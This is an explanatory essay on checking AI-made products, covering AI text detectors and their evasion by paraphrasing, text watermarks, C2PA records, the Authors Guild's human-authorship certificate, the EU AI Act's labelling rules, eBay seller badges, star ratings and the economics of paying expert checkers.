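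The best detectors are now good enough to estimate how many novels contain AI text, but they are much less reliable when someone is trying to hide it. Jabarian and Imas also ran their AI passages through StealthGPT, a service that rewrites text to look human. Pangram still detected almost all the longer ones, but GPTZero missed about half. A seller can also buy the same detector and keep rewriting a book until it passes. At the average price in Jabarian and Imas's test, 2.3 cents a passage, these checks would cost a seller almost nothing, and Amazon could check one passage from every new e-book for under $7,000 a month.

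AI detectors vary widely in how well they recognise human writing. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* reports that the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, ran ten of its own articles from 2020 to 2022 through five detectors. Pangram and Grammarly classed all ten as human. Sidekicker called every one mostly AI-written, and ZeroGPT estimated that 66 percent of an obituary of Joan Didion was AI-written. The Guild says that no publisher should act on a detector's result alone, and that accused authors should always be able to defend themselves. An author can show drafts and notes, but Pangram's chief executive admits that the company can't explain in detail why its program flags a particular text.

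### Marks inside the file

A detector has to guess because nobody marked the text when AI wrote it. A *watermark* is a hidden pattern that the AI system adds as it works. In a method that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, the system uses the previous word to sort its vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half, and then favours green words. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone who has the sorting rule can detect it by counting the green words.

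A 200-word passage written by a person would contain about 100 green words by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7. If an AI system's passage has 140, the chance of a person producing that many is less than one in 50 million. If somebody then rewrites the AI passage so that half the word pairs change, the expected number of green words falls to 120, which about one human text in 350 would reach by chance. Flagging every passage with at least 120 green words would wrongly identify more than 400 of the 150,000 human-written e-books a month as AI-generated.

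Longer texts avoid that problem, because a whole book edited to the same degree would still have far too many green words to be an accident. But the pattern disappears if the seller uses another AI system, one without a watermark, to rewrite every sentence. Someone who runs a freely available model on their own computer can also turn the watermark off. And a shop needs the sorting rule, or access to a checking service, from every AI company whose output it wants to recognise.

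A signed record instead shows where an authentic file came from. The best-known standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of technology and media companies. A camera that follows it calculates a digital fingerprint of each photograph and signs the fingerprint with a secret key. Editing software can add a signed entry for each change. Anyone can check the signatures and confirm that the file hasn't changed since it was last signed.

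These records are easy to lose. Resizing a picture, converting it, taking a screenshot or uploading it to some social networks can strip them out, as ComplianceHub.Wiki, a website on regulation, points out. Buyers can therefore infer little from a missing record, at least until most honest sellers have one. An intact record can also mislead, since a camera will sign a photograph of a screen showing an AI image. Records can't help much with books, because a person can type out AI text by hand.

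### A certificate for human authors

The Authors Guild lets authors print its "Human Authored" logo on a book after registering it. According to the Guild, the author signs a licence stating that the book contains no more than a trivial amount of AI-generated text. Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Opens Human Authored Certification to All U.S. Authors and Publishers* (2026) reports that non-members pay $10 a title and must pass an identity check by an outside company. Readers can look up each title's number in a public database.

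The certificate relies on the author's word. The $10 fee can't separate honest authors from cheats, because both pay the same, but the risk of being caught might. If the mark brings in an extra $100 of sales and a cheat has a 5 percent chance of exposure, cheating pays unless exposure costs more than $1,800. The identity check helps, since an exposed author can't simply come back under a new pen name. The Guild also limits authors to ten titles a year without special permission, so the mark is of little use to someone who publishes ten books a week.

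A reader who sees the mark learns that a named person has made a legal promise about how they wrote the book, but the book may still be dull or wrong. A book without the mark may also be human-written, since its author may never have heard of the scheme. If many readers came to expect the mark, authors who don't register would lose sales, much as a label may hurt careful AI users.

### What European law now requires

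The European Union has made some of this marking compulsory. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of its AI Act has required companies that supply AI systems to mark the text, images, audio and video these systems generate so that software can recognise them as AI-generated. An amendment adopted in July gave suppliers until December 2 to do this for systems already on the market, so nobody can yet measure the effect.

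People who use AI professionally have a separate duty to tell the public that certain content is AI-made. The duty covers *deepfakes*, which are AI-made images, audio or video that resemble real people, things or events and could pass for authentic. It also covers published text that informs the public on matters of public interest, including health and consumer safety. Anyone who regularly earns money from such work counts as a professional, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The text needs no label if someone with relevant knowledge has reviewed its substance, which takes more than running a spell-checker, and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it.

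The European Commission's July guidelines (2026) give many examples. The table applies the rules to the kinds of product AI has made cheap. Its entry on shop descriptions follows PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label*.

| Made with AI | Does it need a label that buyers can see? |
|---|---|
| Text of a novel | No |
| Medical guide | Probably, unless a qualified person has reviewed it and somebody takes legal responsibility |
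| Picture that makes a product look better than it is | Yes |
| Song in the style of an existing artist | Yes, but in a way that doesn't spoil the listening |
| Code of an app | No |
| Text of a product description in a shop | No, unless it makes claims about health, safety or sustainability |

Most AI-made e-books and apps therefore need no visible label. Suppliers must still put an invisible mark in a novel's text, but a reader would need software to find it. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, making text marks that survive paraphrasing is an unsolved problem. Suppliers don't have to mark source code.

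The law also requires makers, not shops, to label AI content. William Fry's *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations* explains that a company that only distributes other people's AI content has no labelling duty, though the guidelines encourage it to preserve existing marks. National authorities would have to find hundreds of thousands of small sellers, many of them outside Europe, while a few large shops already know which books their authors have declared to contain AI content. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, which is a serious threat to an AI company but hardly one to someone selling books under an invented name.

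A voluntary code of practice sets out how to comply with the law. The European Commission published the final version on June 10, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to its *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply, while others have to prove that their own methods are adequate. The code calls for both digitally signed records and invisible watermarks, so that one can survive if the other is lost.

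### A stricter badge on eBay

None of this helps a buyer judge whether a product is good. For that, shops can use earlier buyers' experiences, and a study of eBay shows how much the results depend on the standard shops set. *Raising the Bar* (2023), by Xiang Hui, Maryam Saeedi, Giancarlo Spagnolo and Steven Tadelis, examines what happened after eBay replaced its badge for trusted sellers in 2009 with one that was harder to earn. It compares product categories where many sellers lost the badge with those where few did.

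More new sellers entered the categories where the badge had become scarcer. These newcomers included more very good and more very poor sellers, and fewer of middling quality.

For example, suppose sellers' quality ranges evenly from 0 to 100 and buyers see only whether a seller has the badge. If the badge requires a quality of 50, buyers expect 75 from sellers who have it and 25 from the rest. If it requires 80, they expect 90 and 40. The stricter badge helps a seller of quality 90, who is no longer grouped with sellers between 50 and 80, and a seller of quality 10, who now is. A seller of quality 60 loses the badge, so buyers expect 40 instead of 75.

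A strict badge thus rewards excellent newcomers if they can earn it soon enough, but it also protects poor ones. A shop that wants fewer bad products would need another way to deal with the worst sellers, such as removing those who cheat.

### What ratings are worth

Star ratings extend the same idea to every product that has found some buyers. In *Digitization and Pre-purchase Information* (2021), Reimers and Waldfogel estimated how professional reviews and Amazon's star ratings affect book sales, and used those effects to estimate how much each benefits readers. The ratings added more than ten times as much consumer surplus as the professional reviews. Any book with a few readers can get a rating, including the many that critics can't cover.

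That was before AI tripled the number of new e-books, and ratings help least with the added books. AI books in the 2026 sample had 5.9 ratings on average, compared with 81.9 for human-written ones, partly because the AI books are newer. A few popular titles account for much of the AI average, so a typical AI book has fewer ratings. When a book has only three ratings, one fake or careless rating can change its score by more than a star.

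Ratings also miss faults that buyers don't notice, such as errors in a guide to medicines or data leaks in an app. Someone with the right knowledge has to check such products.

### Who should pay for checking

Buyers who each check a product themselves repeat the same work. Hiring a pharmacist for ten hours at $100 an hour to check a guide to medicines costs $1,000, or $2 a copy if the guide sells 500 copies. No single reader would pay $1,000, and if one did, the others could use the result for free. The seller or the shop therefore has to pay.

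Sellers who choose and pay their own checkers can pick lenient ones. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. The auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors in this group reported more truthfully, and the factories cut pollution. A shop could do something similar by charging sellers a fee and choosing the checker itself.

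A compulsory check would add a fixed cost, though, and would keep out the same small products that the cost of writing used to keep out. AI can write the birdwatchers' marsh guide for $1.50, and its 20 buyers bring in $120. If an expert had to spend three hours at $50 an hour confirming its paths and tide times, publishing it would lose money.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu expect this problem to spread through the whole economy. They argue that as AI does more of the work, people's capacity to check the results and take responsibility for them becomes the scarce resource. Income should then move towards those who hold trustworthy records or are willing to insure an outcome. They also warn that makers gain from releasing unchecked work because other people bear part of the harm.

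The argument is strongest for medical guides and apps that handle private data, and much weaker for songs, pictures and simple games. It also depends on AI remaining a poor checker. Suppose a guide contains 100 errors. An AI checker that catches 90 percent of them leaves ten. But if it misses half the errors because it has the same weaknesses as the writer, and catches 90 percent of the rest, it leaves 55.

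A checker avoids the shared blind spots when it can compare a claim with an independent source. An AI system can look up every tide time in the official tables and every restaurant in a business register. If that adds $2 to the cost, or 10 cents a reader, the marsh guide is worth producing again. The footpaths are harder to check, because somebody still has to walk them if no reliable map shows them.
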